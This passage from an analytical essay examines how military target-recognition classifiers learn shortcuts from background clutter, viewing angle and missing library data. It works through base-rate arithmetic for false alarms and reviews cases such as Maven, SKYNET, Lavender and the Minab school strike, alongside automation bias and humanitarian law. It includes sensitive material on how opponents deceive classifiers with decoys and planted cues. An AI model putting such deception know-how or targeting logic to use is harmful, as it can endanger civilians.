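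The 63.3% on ATRNet-STAR is harder to interpret. The radar recorded each view in four polarisations, which are different orientations of the transmitted and received waves. The four images show the same vehicle on the same patch of ground, and a random split can put some in the training set and others in the test set. Shaya limited training to 800 images per type, or about 30% of the dataset after setting some aside for validation. At that rate, roughly two thirds of the test images would have had at least one of the other three images of the same view in training. The network may therefore have recognised individual patches of ground as well as terrain typical of a vehicle type.

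Some background-only images may also contain part of the vehicle's shadow. At a depression angle of 15°, a shadow on flat ground is 3.7 times as long as the vehicle is tall, so a 3-metre-high truck casts a shadow about 11 metres long. If each pixel covers about as much ground as the radar's stated resolution, the square reached only 5 or 6 metres from the vehicle's centre. The visible end of the shadow could then reveal the vehicle's height, which is an intended cue.

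The vehicle-only images have the opposite problem, since about two thirds of a typical one showed ground and shadow. The median box around a vehicle in ATRNet-STAR measures 45 by 45 pixels, while the square measured 80 by 80.

### How much an ordinary classifier uses the background

Shaya trained and tested each network with the same kind of mask, so the 73.3% on MSTAR does not show how much a network trained on whole images uses the background. Belloni and colleagues came closer to measuring this by training one network on whole MSTAR images and hiding parts of them only during testing. Accuracy fell from 98% to 27% when they hid the vehicle and to 33% when they hid the clutter.

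How much the network relied on each part of the image varied by vehicle. With the vehicle hidden, it recognised 88% of BRDM-2 reconnaissance vehicles and 97% of ZIL trucks, but no more than 5% of any of six other types. It recognised 99% of ZSU anti-aircraft vehicles when only the vehicle was visible. Belloni and colleagues suggest that the network might default to "ZIL" when it is uncertain, so the ZIL result may be misleading. Blacking out part of an image also produces a picture unlike any in training, which could lower accuracy even if the hidden part contained no cue.

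Li and colleagues measured the contribution of each region with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. The players here are the target (T), the shadow (S) and the clutter (C), and the result v is the network's score for the correct vehicle when only some regions are visible. The clutter's contribution is

φ(C) = ⅓[v(C) − v(∅)] + ⅙[v(C,T) − v(T)] + ⅙[v(C,S) − v(S)] + ⅓[v(C,T,S) − v(T,S)].

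Each bracket is the change in score from adding the clutter to a different combination of regions, and weighting the changes by the fractions averages them over every order in which the regions could be added.

The clutter's share of the total ranged from 27% to 50% across eight networks. It was highest for a small ConvNeXt, in which the vehicle contributed 27%. For another network, the clutter's share rose early in training and then fell. Li and colleagues then randomly adjusted the clutter's brightness so that it no longer identified the vehicle. This reduced the clutter's contribution, but networks with many parameters still used its texture.

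According to Shaya, Schumacher and colleagues found in 2004 and 2005 that several recognition methods scored well on MSTAR by using clutter that was identical in training and test images. They warned against extrapolating the scores to real conditions. Geng and colleagues later replaced the clutter in the test images with other clutter, and accuracy fell to between 50% and 60%. This is stronger evidence than a black mask provides, because the network still received a complete picture of a vehicle on the ground.

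*Feature Relevance Evaluation using Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP* (2022) used saliency maps and reached the opposite conclusion, that its MSTAR network relied only on information from the target. In 2018, Heiligers and Huizing had applied one of the same techniques to a network with 97.6% accuracy and found that it relied on clutter for six of the ten vehicles. Both findings could be correct for their respective networks, since equally accurate networks can rely on different cues. But saliency maps don't show how a network performs when the ground around the target changes.

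### The same vehicles in new scenes

In the official scene-change test of ATRNet-STAR, networks train on images of vehicles in sandstone and bare-soil scenes, then try to recognise vehicles in city, factory and woodland scenes. Shaya's whole-image network scored 96.8% on held-out images from the training scenes and 22.8% on the new scenes. Liu and colleagues had suspected that the background interfered with recognition, and the masked images made it possible to test this.

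On the new scenes, the vehicle-only network scored 30.8%, eight points more than the whole-image network, and it was ahead in all three. If the new backgrounds had merely been uninformative, the two should have scored about the same. The whole-image network had probably learned to associate certain ground with certain vehicles, which led to wrong answers elsewhere. The background-only network's results support this explanation. It scored 75.6% on the training scenes but only 6.9% on the new ones, barely more than the 5.2% achieved from the position of the square. Shaya did not analyse which wrong vehicles the whole-image network chose, so unfamiliar clutter may also have disrupted recognition without favouring any particular answer.

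Removing the background outside the square recovered only 8 of the 74 percentage points that the whole-image network lost. The ground inside the square had changed too. Buildings and trees can block the radar's view of a vehicle, and echoes from nearby treetops can overlap with those from the vehicle. Only 11 of the 40 types appeared on bare soil, so the network had seen the other 29 in only one kind of scene.

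Some other designs did better in Liu and colleagues' own tests. The best network, which was trained to outline the vehicle as well as name it, reached 33.6%. Two networks that also used the phase of the radar waves (where each echo falls in the wave's cycle) scored 26.1% and 29.7%. Shaya used only the strength of the echoes and lists this among the study's limitations.

### A model trained on radar images

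Shaya also tested SARATR-X, a foundation model (a network trained on a large dataset so that others can adapt it to particular tasks). Its developers had trained it to fill in hidden parts of about 180,000 radar images. ConvNeXt had learned from photographs before Shaya adapted it to radar, so SARATR-X might be expected to rely more on the vehicle.

On whole images, SARATR-X did about as well as ConvNeXt, with 99.1% on MSTAR and 91.3% on the random split of ATRNet-STAR. With the vehicle removed, it scored 79.2% and 67.5%, six and four points more than ConvNeXt. The difference appeared with every seed. Shaya concludes that SARATR-X relies more on the background. The test measures this only indirectly, because the adapted networks could use only what remained after the vehicles were removed. It shows that SARATR-X can extract more information from the background, which makes greater reliance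 likely.

Shaya suggests that filling in missing parts of radar images may teach a network a lot about terrain texture, but did not test this. In the new scenes, SARATR-X scored 16.8% on whole images and 26.1% on vehicle-only images, so the background misled it too. It ranked behind ConvNeXt, but this is less informative because Liu and colleagues found the opposite order with different training settings. Shaya tested only one foundation model and one way of adapting it, and did not search for the best settings for either network.

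### Changes in viewing angle

Changing the depression angle alters the vehicle's appearance as well as its shadow and surroundings. To measure the effect, Shaya trained networks on every combination of one, two or three of the four angles in ATRNet-STAR and tested them on the remaining angles. Each network received 230 images per vehicle type for training and validation, however many angles they covered.

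Average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% at a gap of 30° and 26% at 45°. But a network trained at 45° scored higher on images taken at 15° (47.4%) than on images taken at 60° (41.6%), even though 60° is half as far from the training angle. Shaya tentatively suggests that shadows and echoes change fastest when the radar points steeply downward.

Covering more angles did not help when the total number of images stayed the same. At a gap of 15°, accuracy averaged 57.9% with one training angle, 57.5% with two and 56.3% with three. Adding a distant angle could lower accuracy. Networks trained only at 30° scored 71.0% at 45°, while those trained at 15° and 30° scored 63.9%, because they had fewer images from 30°, the more useful angle. A larger dataset might produce a different result. The available angles differ by at least 15°, so Shaya could not measure how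 quickly accuracy falls across smaller gaps.

In Liu and colleagues' tests, changes in other radar settings lowered scores less. Their ConvNeXt network scored 88.4% after a change of frequency band and 83.1% after a change of polarisation. But when a network had seen vehicles from only one sixth of the compass directions, the best design recognised just 29.0% of vehicles seen from the other directions.

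### Vehicles missing from the reference library

In practice, the image library used to train or check a recognition system may show most vehicles from a particular angle but lack that view of a few. Shaya imitated this by training the network on 30 vehicle types at two angles and another ten at only the first, with the same total number of images for each type. Shaya then tested the network on images from the second angle, and repeated the experiment with different groups of ten until each of the 40 types had lacked that angle in training once.

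| Training angle of the missing types, and test angle | Accuracy when no type had images at the test angle | Accuracy on missing types when the other 30 had them | Accuracy on the other 30 types | Missing types named as one of the other 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° and 45° | 71.0% | 68.6% | 85.6% | 26.4% |
| 15° and 45° | 41.0% | 28.7% | 81.1% | 68.7% |
| 15° and 60° | 22.4% | 9.0% | 68.6% | 89.5% |

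Giving the network images of other vehicles at the test angle made it worse at recognising the 10 types missing from those images. Every training image from that angle showed one of the other 30 types, so the angle became a spurious cue for them. With the largest gap, the network mistook a missing type for one of the 30 in 89.5% of images, compared with 75% for random guessing among all 40. These mistakes made up about 98% of its errors on the missing types.

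Shaya describes the errors as confident identifications, but measured only which answer the network chose, not its confidence. The network had no "unknown" option, so it always had to name one of the 40 types. With the largest gap, accuracy on the missing group ranged from 2.7% to 13.1%, depending on which vehicles were missing. Shaya tried only three pairs of angles and one way of dividing the vehicles into groups. Since the radar's angle is known, Shaya suggests referring an image to an analyst when the library has no image of a possible vehicle from a similar angle.

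### The Air Force test

In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence official, described a failed test of an experimental target-recognition program. Defense One reported his account in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program first had to find one surface-to-surface missile using a sensor that viewed it at an angle. It then had to find several missiles using a different sensor that looked almost straight down. Simpson said the program was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but assigned 90% confidence to its answers.

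If a program is well calibrated, about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. The Air Force program's confidence was about 65 percentage points higher than its accuracy. Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data.

The program failed badly on shifted data, but the test does not show that it had learned a particular shortcut. The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, and Simpson did not identify a cue that had misled the program. The program may have relied on the background, or the missiles may have looked too different from above. His account also omits the number of test images and how the Air Force measured accuracy. Air Force Times wrote in 2026 that the program had scored 25% "in real conditions", but Simpson had described a test on data from a second sensor, not use in combat.

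### Infrared and drone video

Thermal infrared cameras show differences in heat and are common on military vehicles and drones. In *YOLOatr*, Safdar, Akram and colleagues (2025) trained a system to find and identify four types of vehicle in US Army infrared videos recorded in a desert. The training images came from distances of 1 to 2.5 kilometres. The system's average precision was 99.6% on other images from those distances, but 37.7% at 3 kilometres. An unmodified version of the same network fell from 99.4% to 26.3%.

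Safdar and colleagues suggest that the score dropped because the vehicles appeared smaller and less detailed at the longer distance and the clutter had changed, but they did not test these explanations separately. A vehicle at 3 kilometres looks only one sixth smaller than at 2.5 kilometres, so size alone probably does not explain such a large drop. The way they divided the data may also have contributed. Each one-minute video contained 1,800 frames, and they split frames from the same distances between training and testing, so the 99.6% may partly reflect near-duplicates of training frames.

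Infrared drone detectors also perform worse on unfamiliar data. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) compared detectors across five datasets. On one dataset, 3% of detections were false when the detector had trained on data from the same source, and 76% were false when it had trained on data from elsewhere. The number of training images alone did not determine how well a detector worked on other datasets.

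The datasets can differ in many ways at once. *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026) describes large differences in altitude, viewpoint, weather and sensors, both within and between collections of infrared drone images. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025), which covers aerial images of vehicles more generally, adds differences in road networks, urban layouts and the vehicles themselves. When a detector scores lower in a new region, we therefore cannot tell from the score which difference caused the drop.

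Evidence from recent wars is limited. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) tested a vision-language model on 289 pictures of military vehicles cropped from three public videos from Ukraine. It correctly identified the kind of vehicle in 81% of pictures from the first video, 45% from the second and 88% from the third. The researchers attribute the variation to video quality. They had not trained the model on their own military dataset, so these errors are not evidence of a shortcut learned from one. They also note that military images tend to show less varied surroundings than ordinary photographs, which leaves fewer examples of the same vehicle on different ground.

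Low accuracy in military use is not necessarily evidence of a learned shortcut. Ihor Matviyuk, the director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Air Force Times in 2026 that automatic targeting captured less than half of the targets because they were camouflaged. The same article cites Pentagon figures, published by Bloomberg in 2024, for Maven, a US military targeting platform. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. Camouflage and poor visibility hide the intended cues, so they can cause errors even in a classifier that has learned no shortcut.

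## What a shortcut does when the output guides the use of force

In a laboratory test, a vehicle classifier that mistakes a bus for a tank only gets a lower score, but in military use the same mistake can contribute to an attack. How easily this happens depends on the steps between the classifier's output and the firing of a weapon.

### From output to attack

*Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2024) gives the common definition of an autonomous weapon system as a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without human intervention. US policy uses much the same definition. A person still launches the weapon and normally limits where and for how long it may search, but does not choose the individual target.

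For example, the software of a drone that attacks armoured vehicles might first mark everything in the camera picture that could be a vehicle. A classifier then gives each object a score for "military", and the drone attacks if the score exceeds a threshold and the object is inside the permitted area. A lower threshold catches more military vehicles but causes more false alarms. If the classifier has learned a shortcut, a tractor on the kind of ground where the training tanks stood can score above the threshold, and the drone then attacks it without anyone looking at the picture first. The risk is greater if the classifier has no "unknown" category, as in Shaya's test with vehicles missing from the library.

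A decision-support system proposes or ranks targets for the people who decide whether to attack. The main American one is the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes how it combines satellite images, radar and intelligence reports, suggests possible targets, and helps staff rank them and choose munitions. Fixed targets usually come from lists that analysts have built over years. Military lawyers examine the lists, and reviewers look at each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems odd, they can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images.

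These steps give people several chances to catch an error, if they have time to look. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 war with Iran, ten times as many as would have been possible before. Many people worked in parallel and had prepared some targets long before, but a tenfold increase in strikes still requires ten times as much checking.

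### The arithmetic of rare targets

Suppose a classifier scans 1,000 vehicles, of which 10 are military. Of the 990 civilian vehicles, 90 share a spurious cue with the military vehicles in the training data, such as standing on bare soil. The classifier labels half of these 90 as military, but only 1% of the other 900. It therefore raises 45 + 9 = 54 false alarms.

The false-alarm rate is the share of non-targets that the classifier labels as targets, here 54/990, or 5.5%. This is an average over all the civilian vehicles. The rate is 50% for those with the cue, which make up one eleventh of the civilian vehicles but account for five sixths of the false alarms.

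If the classifier detects 95% of the military vehicles, it finds 9.5 of the 10 on average. Of its 63.5 alarms, 54 are false, or about 85%. In general, if d is the detection rate, f the false-alarm rate and π the share of vehicles that are military, the probability that an alarm is correct is

P(military | alarm) = dπ / (dπ + f(1 − π)).

With d = 0.95, f = 0.055 and π = 0.01, this gives 15%. On a test set in which half of the vehicles were military, 95% of the same classifier's alarms would be correct. A developer could truthfully report that figure to a unit that will work where one vehicle in a hundred is military. Overall accuracy is also misleading, because the classifier labels about 95% of the 1,000 vehicles correctly, while a program that never raised an alarm would label 99% correctly.

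The share of civilian vehicles that carry the cue also differs from place to place. The next table keeps everything else the same.

| Civilian vehicles with the cue | False alarms | Average false-alarm rate | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1% | 51% |
| 90 of 990 | 54 | 5.5% | 85% |
| Half | 252 | 26% | 96% |
| All | 495 | 50% | 98% |

In the first row, half of the alarms are false even without a shortcut and with a false-alarm rate of just 1%, because targets are rare. The shortcut makes the number of false alarms depend on something the unit may not know about. If the unit moves from a town with paved streets to a district where every vehicle stands on bare soil, false alarms rise fiftyfold, although nobody has changed the software.

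These numbers are invented, but infrared drone detectors also showed a large jump in false detections when their training data came from another source.

### One error in every copy

A soldier who believes that every pickup truck with a tarpaulin is hostile endangers the people that soldier meets. A model with the same shortcut endangers people wherever it is used, because its developers install the same parameters on every drone or terminal, and each copy gives the same answer to the same picture. A 50% false-alarm rate for vehicles on bare soil would therefore affect every copy.

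Checking with a second model therefore helps less than it seems. A second copy of the same model would repeat all 54 false alarms. A different model with the same average false-alarm rate and independent errors would repeat about three. If that model had learned the same shortcut but its errors were otherwise independent, it would repeat about 23. Models from different developers can share a shortcut, as Yang, Lee and colleagues found when 15 vision-language models failed on cues that had first misled GPT-4o.

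People can share an error too, since a whole unit may have had the same training or heard the same false report. Developers can send a repaired model to every drone at once, whereas retraining thousands of soldiers takes much longer. But developers can only make the repair if someone discovers the shortcut.

### Opponents who change the conditions

A classifier used in war, unlike one that detects pneumonia in hospital X-rays, faces people who try to deceive it. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) describes a test by DARPA, the US military research agency, in which eight Marines tried to get past software trained to recognise Marines. Some somersaulted, some hid under a cardboard box and one posed as a fir tree. The software failed to detect any of them, apparently because it had learned what walking people look like. The test measured missed targets,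 not how often the software would have mistaken a civilian for a Marine.

Missed targets can still raise the share of alarms that are false. Suppose the opponent in the rare-target example learns about the cue and moves its vehicles off bare soil, so the classifier detects only 2 of the 10. The civilian vehicles stay where they are and still cause 54 false alarms, so 96% of the alarms are now false.

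An opponent can also plant the cue to mislead the classifier. *Known Unknowns*, Arthur Holland Michel's report for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, covers both deliberate deception and ordinary changes in conditions. Popular Science's article on the report, *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*, mentions an experiment in which a paper label reading "iPod" made an object recogniser mistake an apple for an iPod. Such deception is older than machine learning. In 2022 Ukraine built wooden copies of its American rocket launchers, and Ukrainian officials told the Washington Post that Russia had fired at least ten cruise missiles at them. Human analysts can presumably learn to look for decoys after a few such failures, while a trained model keeps making the same mistake until someone retrains it.

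### Missing answers and irreversible harm

After a mistaken strike, the evidence may be rubble in territory the attacker cannot enter, and the attacker may have reasons not to investigate. On 29 August 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Military officials first said the strike had destroyed a car bomb belonging to the Islamic State group. They admitted the mistake 19 days later, after journalists had traced the driver's movements and found that he worked for an aid organisation. People had misidentified the driver, but a classifier's false alarm would be just as hard to uncover.

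An undiscovered error can also enter the next training set. If a database records the Kabul car as a confirmed hostile vehicle, a model trained on it learns from a wrong label. Blanchard and Bruun describe a related problem in which forces watch some places or groups more closely than others and therefore attack them more often. The record of past targets then reflects where the forces looked as well as where their enemies were. Even if that record is accurate, a model trained on it can learn to treat living in a closely watched district as a sign of hostility.

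Employers can reconsider an applicant and doctors can repeat an X-ray, but nobody can undo a death. Branwen argues that shortcuts correct themselves because each failure supplies a counterexample, but developers can rely on this only if the early failures are tolerable. At 1,000 strikes a day, a systematic error could kill people in many places before an investigator reached the first site.

### Reviewers who see the same cue

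A person who checks a classifier's output may have no more information than the classifier had. Suppose a reviewer receives a blurred image of a truck on a desert track, labeled "missile launcher". The track makes the label look plausible to the reviewer for the same reason that it misled the model. Because the reviewer relies on the same cue, they will approve many of the false alarms that the review is meant to catch.

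Reviewers may also accept an output that other information contradicts, which psychologists call automation bias. Crootof considers it a main cause of the 1988 disaster in which the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. By Crootof's account, the ship's combat system marked the airliner with the symbol for a fighter jet, and the crew fired even though a fighter is half the size of a passenger plane and other evidence also contradicted the symbol.

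In March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning from Iraq and killed both crew members. The battery's software had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radar stations. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the software's criteria for such missiles were very broad, and that the battery's crew had learned in training to react quickly and trust the system. Engineers had written those criteria by hand, so this was not a learned shortcut. The battery's crew still had the same task as someone reviewing a classifier's output, and they had about a minute to do it.

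People do not always defer to a system's output. In 1983 a Soviet satellite early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false because he expected a real first strike to involve far more missiles, and ground radar did not confirm any. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on high clouds for missile launches. A reviewer with only the classifier's picture and score lacks what Petrov had, which was information from outside the system and a reason to expect a real attack to look different.

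Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how much people defer to advice by asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with help from either a person or an AI system. People with a little knowledge of AI relied on it too much, while those with almost none tended to distrust it. More knowledge reduced both errors. The participants were members of the public doing an online task, so the effect may be larger or smaller for trained staff in combat.

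Telling reviewers to be careful does not solve the problem if they do not know what to look for. Popular Science describes a 2020 product demonstration in which a sensor company executive said that its software could tell military from civilian vehicles, while the video on display marked a tree and a man walking through a car park as identical targets. A soldier who had seen that video could watch for confusion between people and trees. But if an error had never appeared in testing, soldiers would have no particular reason to doubt the output until after they had fired. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses raised a similar concern before the US Congress in September 2026, saying that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control.

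### SKYNET's search for couriers

Systems that select people have to use indirect signs, because nothing visible defines a member of an armed group the way its shape defines a tank. Blanchard and Bruun warn that bias may arise if developers use age, gender or race as proxies for combatant status. Phone records and travel are less obviously discriminatory proxies, but they can also mislead.

The best-documented example is a US National Security Agency (NSA) program that searched Pakistani phone records for al-Qaeda couriers. The NSA's *SKYNET* (2012), a set of slides that Edward Snowden leaked and the news site The Intercept published, describes how the program worked. Analysts had the phone records of only seven known couriers. They held out each one in turn, trained a model to distinguish the other six from ordinary Pakistanis, and checked whether it could find the missing one. To represent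 ordinary Pakistanis, they used 100,000 randomly chosen phone numbers, which they assumed did not belong to targets.

One of the models was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It was trained only on the known couriers, and at a threshold where it missed half of them, it flagged 0.18% of the random numbers. The slides also describe tests on 55 million phone numbers. At the same rate, the model would flag about 99,000 of them. If 1,000 of the 55 million belonged to couriers and the model found 500, more than 99% of its alarms would be false. The NSA probably did not use the model this way, since the slides also evaluate just the top 100 or 500 numbers on a ranked list. Of the top 100, one was already under NSA surveillance, compared with 0.13 expected by chance. The slides call this a sevenfold improvement, but it is based on a single phone number.

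Patrick Ball, director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, criticised the small number of known cases. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* quotes Ball as saying that the assessment would be worthless if the NSA had tested the model on the records used to train it. The slides indicate that analysts left each courier out of training before testing the model on that courier, which answers part of this objection. The seven known couriers may still have shared habits that other couriers lacked, and testing on one of the seven cannot reveal that. SC Magazine's *Is an NSA algorithm really killing thousands of innocent people?* reports that Ball nonetheless called random forests a good algorithm.

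The NSA could have created a spurious cue when it gathered further examples. Analysts searched intelligence reports for the word "courier", extracted the phone numbers, and kept mobile numbers with "interesting" travel. A random forest that was also trained on these numbers had a lower reported false-alarm rate at the same miss rate: 0.008%, or about 4,400 people out of 55 million. But travel would predict being a courier in this training data partly because the analysts had excluded people whose travel was not interesting.

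The slides single out Ahmad Zaidan, then Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, and label him a member of al-Qaeda, which he denied. Zaidan travelled to places such as Peshawar and met militants to interview them for his work. Couriers and reporters both make such trips and contacts, so one would expect a model that relied on this information to give Zaidan a high score. A high score does not prove that the model learned a shortcut, because nobody outside the NSA has tested how the score would change with different travel records. It is also unclear whether the model led analysts to suspect that he belonged to al-Qaeda or whether they already suspected him.

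No published evidence connects a drone strike to SKYNET's scores, though the website Ars Technica suggested in 2016 that the program might have led to the deaths of thousands of innocent people. The program's purpose also makes a direct connection less likely, because the NSA was looking for couriers who could lead it to senior figures, and dead couriers could not have done so. But surveillance can contribute to a later decision to attack, and the slides do not show what the agency did with the phone numbers it found.

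### Lavender and the selection of suspected militants

In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in the Israeli-Palestinian publication +972 Magazine on an Israeli system called Lavender, relying on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza. They said that Lavender gave almost every person in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to an armed group, based on features it had learned from known members. These features could include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, or frequently changing phones or addresses. The officers said Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war.

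The officers said that the army approved wide use of the lists after staff manually checked a sample of several hundred people and found about 90% of the identifications correct. If the same rate held for all 37,000, about 3,700 people would have been wrongly identified, even though the false-alarm rate in a population of some 2.3 million would be only 0.16%. War drives many civilians to change phones and addresses, so the error rate may not have stayed at 10%.

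One officer said that the training data included employees of Gaza's internal security ministry, such as civil defence workers, whom the officer did not regard as militants. Labelling them as militants would be biased, and a model trained on those labels would learn to select other civil defence workers. Abraham's sources also described errors involving relatives of militants and people who had acquired a militant's old phone. In those cases the model seems to have relied on a spurious cue, such as phone history from before the phone changed hands.

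By this account, one officer spent about 20 seconds reviewing each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. This check catches cases in which a woman is using a suspect's phone, but it cannot distinguish a militant from a male relative or a male civil defence worker.

The Israeli army denied that it uses an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said that analysts must examine each target independently. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute because the army has not released the system's training data or test results, and Abraham's sources are anonymous. The account should be treated as detailed testimony about how a shortcut and a cursory review could combine, not as a measurement of either.

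### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, a US strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media put the toll at 168. The mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to The Korea Times' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). The error therefore lay in the choice of target rather than in the missiles' accuracy.

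Most accounts trace that choice to outdated data. Livingstone (2026) writes in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* that the school stood less than 100 yards from a naval installation of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. It had been inside the installation's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. Sources cited by Egypt Independent said that US intelligence still treated the site as part of the base. An analyst had noticed changes there years earlier, but others missed the note, and the military's computer systems did not share information properly, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report.

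The role of AI is less clear. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Albergotti's sources likewise blamed the people who gather intelligence and compile target lists. According to EconoTimes's summary of an October Bloomberg report, people involved in the military's internal review said that military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, that Maven recommended it for attack, and that some staff at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, trusted Maven's recommendations too much.

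These accounts are compatible, since people may have left a wrong entry in a database and Maven may have turned it into a recommendation. The reports differ on the role of Claude, the Anthropic language model that was part of Maven. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while The New York Times says it does not directly create targets.

No published account describes a classifier that mistook the school for a military building because of a misleading cue. If the database listed the school as a "Revolutionary Guard facility", software could have worked as designed and still recommended it as a target. On present evidence, Minab is a case of outdated data and, if Bloomberg's sources are right, of deference to a machine's recommendation. The Pentagon had not published its investigation by late October, so its findings could change this assessment. Retired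 general David Petraeus said that month that he believed a person had made the final decision, but this was his own judgement, not a finding of the inquiry.

The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026) reports that Central Command has since responded by tightening its procedures and expanding its use of AI to verify intelligence. Albergotti had argued in March that software might have prevented the strike, because a comparison of satellite images would have shown the new wall and separate entrance, and an internet search would have found the school. This is plausible, but it would work only if the software used the new information to check the old label instead of treating the label as true.

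### Whether machines would make fewer mistakes

The roboticist Ronald Arkin makes the best-known case for armed robots in his book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). Soldiers have a strong reason to shoot when in doubt, because waiting to be certain may get them killed. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it has better information, even if the delay leads to its destruction. Arkin also cites a US Army survey from the Iraq war in which about 10% of soldiers and Marines reported mistreating non-combatants or damaging property unnecessarily. He argues that future robots might do better than people in narrowly defined situations, not that existing ones can make reliable moral judgements.

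Human error leaves plenty of room for improvement. Crootof cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents which found that misidentification caused half of all civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan. Crootof argues that confirmation bias, the habit of reading ambiguous facts as support for what one already believes, led the operators in the Kabul strike to see a legitimate target. Even the Vincennes case partly supports Arkin. The US Navy's investigation found that the ship's computers had correctly recorded the airliner as climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending towards them. The investigation named stress as a probable cause.

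A classifier with a lower average error rate than human observers can still put some civilians at greater risk. Suppose human observers had a false-alarm rate of 8% for all 990 civilian vehicles in the rare-target example. They would raise about 79 false alarms, compared with the classifier's 54. But only about 7 of the observers' false alarms would involve the 90 vehicles with the cue, compared with 45 of the classifier's. Replacing the observers with the classifier would lower the average risk to civilians but raise the risk more than sixfold for the drivers of those 90 vehicles, who might be farmers if the cue is bare soil.

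Arkin could reply that a known shortcut is easier to repair than a soldier's fear, which is true once developers have found the shortcut. A fair comparison would also need people and machines to judge the same images under the same conditions. The Pentagon's 2024 figures on Maven are a step toward this, and they show human analysts doing better than the system. But those figures are old for such a fast-moving technology, and they measure how well objects were identified, while Arkin's argument is about decisions to attack under stress.

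### Distinction and precaution

The main treaty rules on choosing targets are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977. The United States has not ratified it but accepts the basic duties of distinction and precaution as customary law.

Distinction requires the parties to a conflict to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. A building is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action and an attack on it offers a definite military advantage. If attackers are unsure whether a school or a house serves a military purpose, the protocol requires them to presume that it does not. A building's use can change while its appearance stays almost the same, as happened in Minab. A classifier that relies on appearance can therefore identify the type of building correctly and still be wrong about its legal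 status.

The principle of precaution requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and to cancel the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not one. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances at the time, so they need not be certain, and the law sets no numerical limit for false alarms. But when 85% of alarms are false, as in the rare-target example, an alarm on its own is poor verification, and a commander who knows the figure would struggle to defend an attack based only on an alarm.

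Commanders may not know the figure. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, stresses that these duties bind people and that machines cannot carry them out. In 2021 it called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and on those that target people. A weapon with an undiscovered shortcut fits the first description because its user cannot foresee which civilian vehicles it will attack. On this view, a low average error rate is not enough, because the user must be able to judge each attack.

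In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, the legal scholar Michael Schmitt (2013) opposes such a ban, arguing that existing law already forbids using a weapon where it cannot distinguish targets and that a ban could deprive commanders of a means of reducing civilian harm. The duty of precaution includes choosing weapons that minimise such harm, so it may favour using a machine that identifies targets better than the available people. Both positions depend on evidence about how the system performs where it will operate, which an average from a test elsewhere cannot provide.

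Investigators have applied these duties to Minab, but their findings are not binding and do not settle the role of AI. Amnesty International concluded that US forces had failed to take feasible precautions. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026) quotes the mission's conclusion that the United States had acted recklessly and that the failure to identify the school went "beyond mere negligence".

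Recklessness would be harder to show if a false alarm came from a shortcut that nobody had detected. Crootof points out that people who do not act wilfully are not guilty of war crimes, and that states owe nothing under the law of state responsibility unless they have committed a wrongful act. Crootof considers these standards appropriate but notes that they leave accidental victims without a remedy, and proposes a separate mechanism to compensate them. It would cover harm from a misleading cue even if nobody could prove who should have found it.

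## Testing across varied scenarios

Scenario testing measures, before deployment, how a classifier's accuracy differs between the conditions it may encounter. Testers choose the conditions deliberately, for example by placing both tanks and tractors on sand, grass and asphalt, and calculate the accuracy for each combination. A few trials can reveal a severe shortcut if the testers vary the right cue, but showing that errors are rare in every combination can take tens of thousands of trials.

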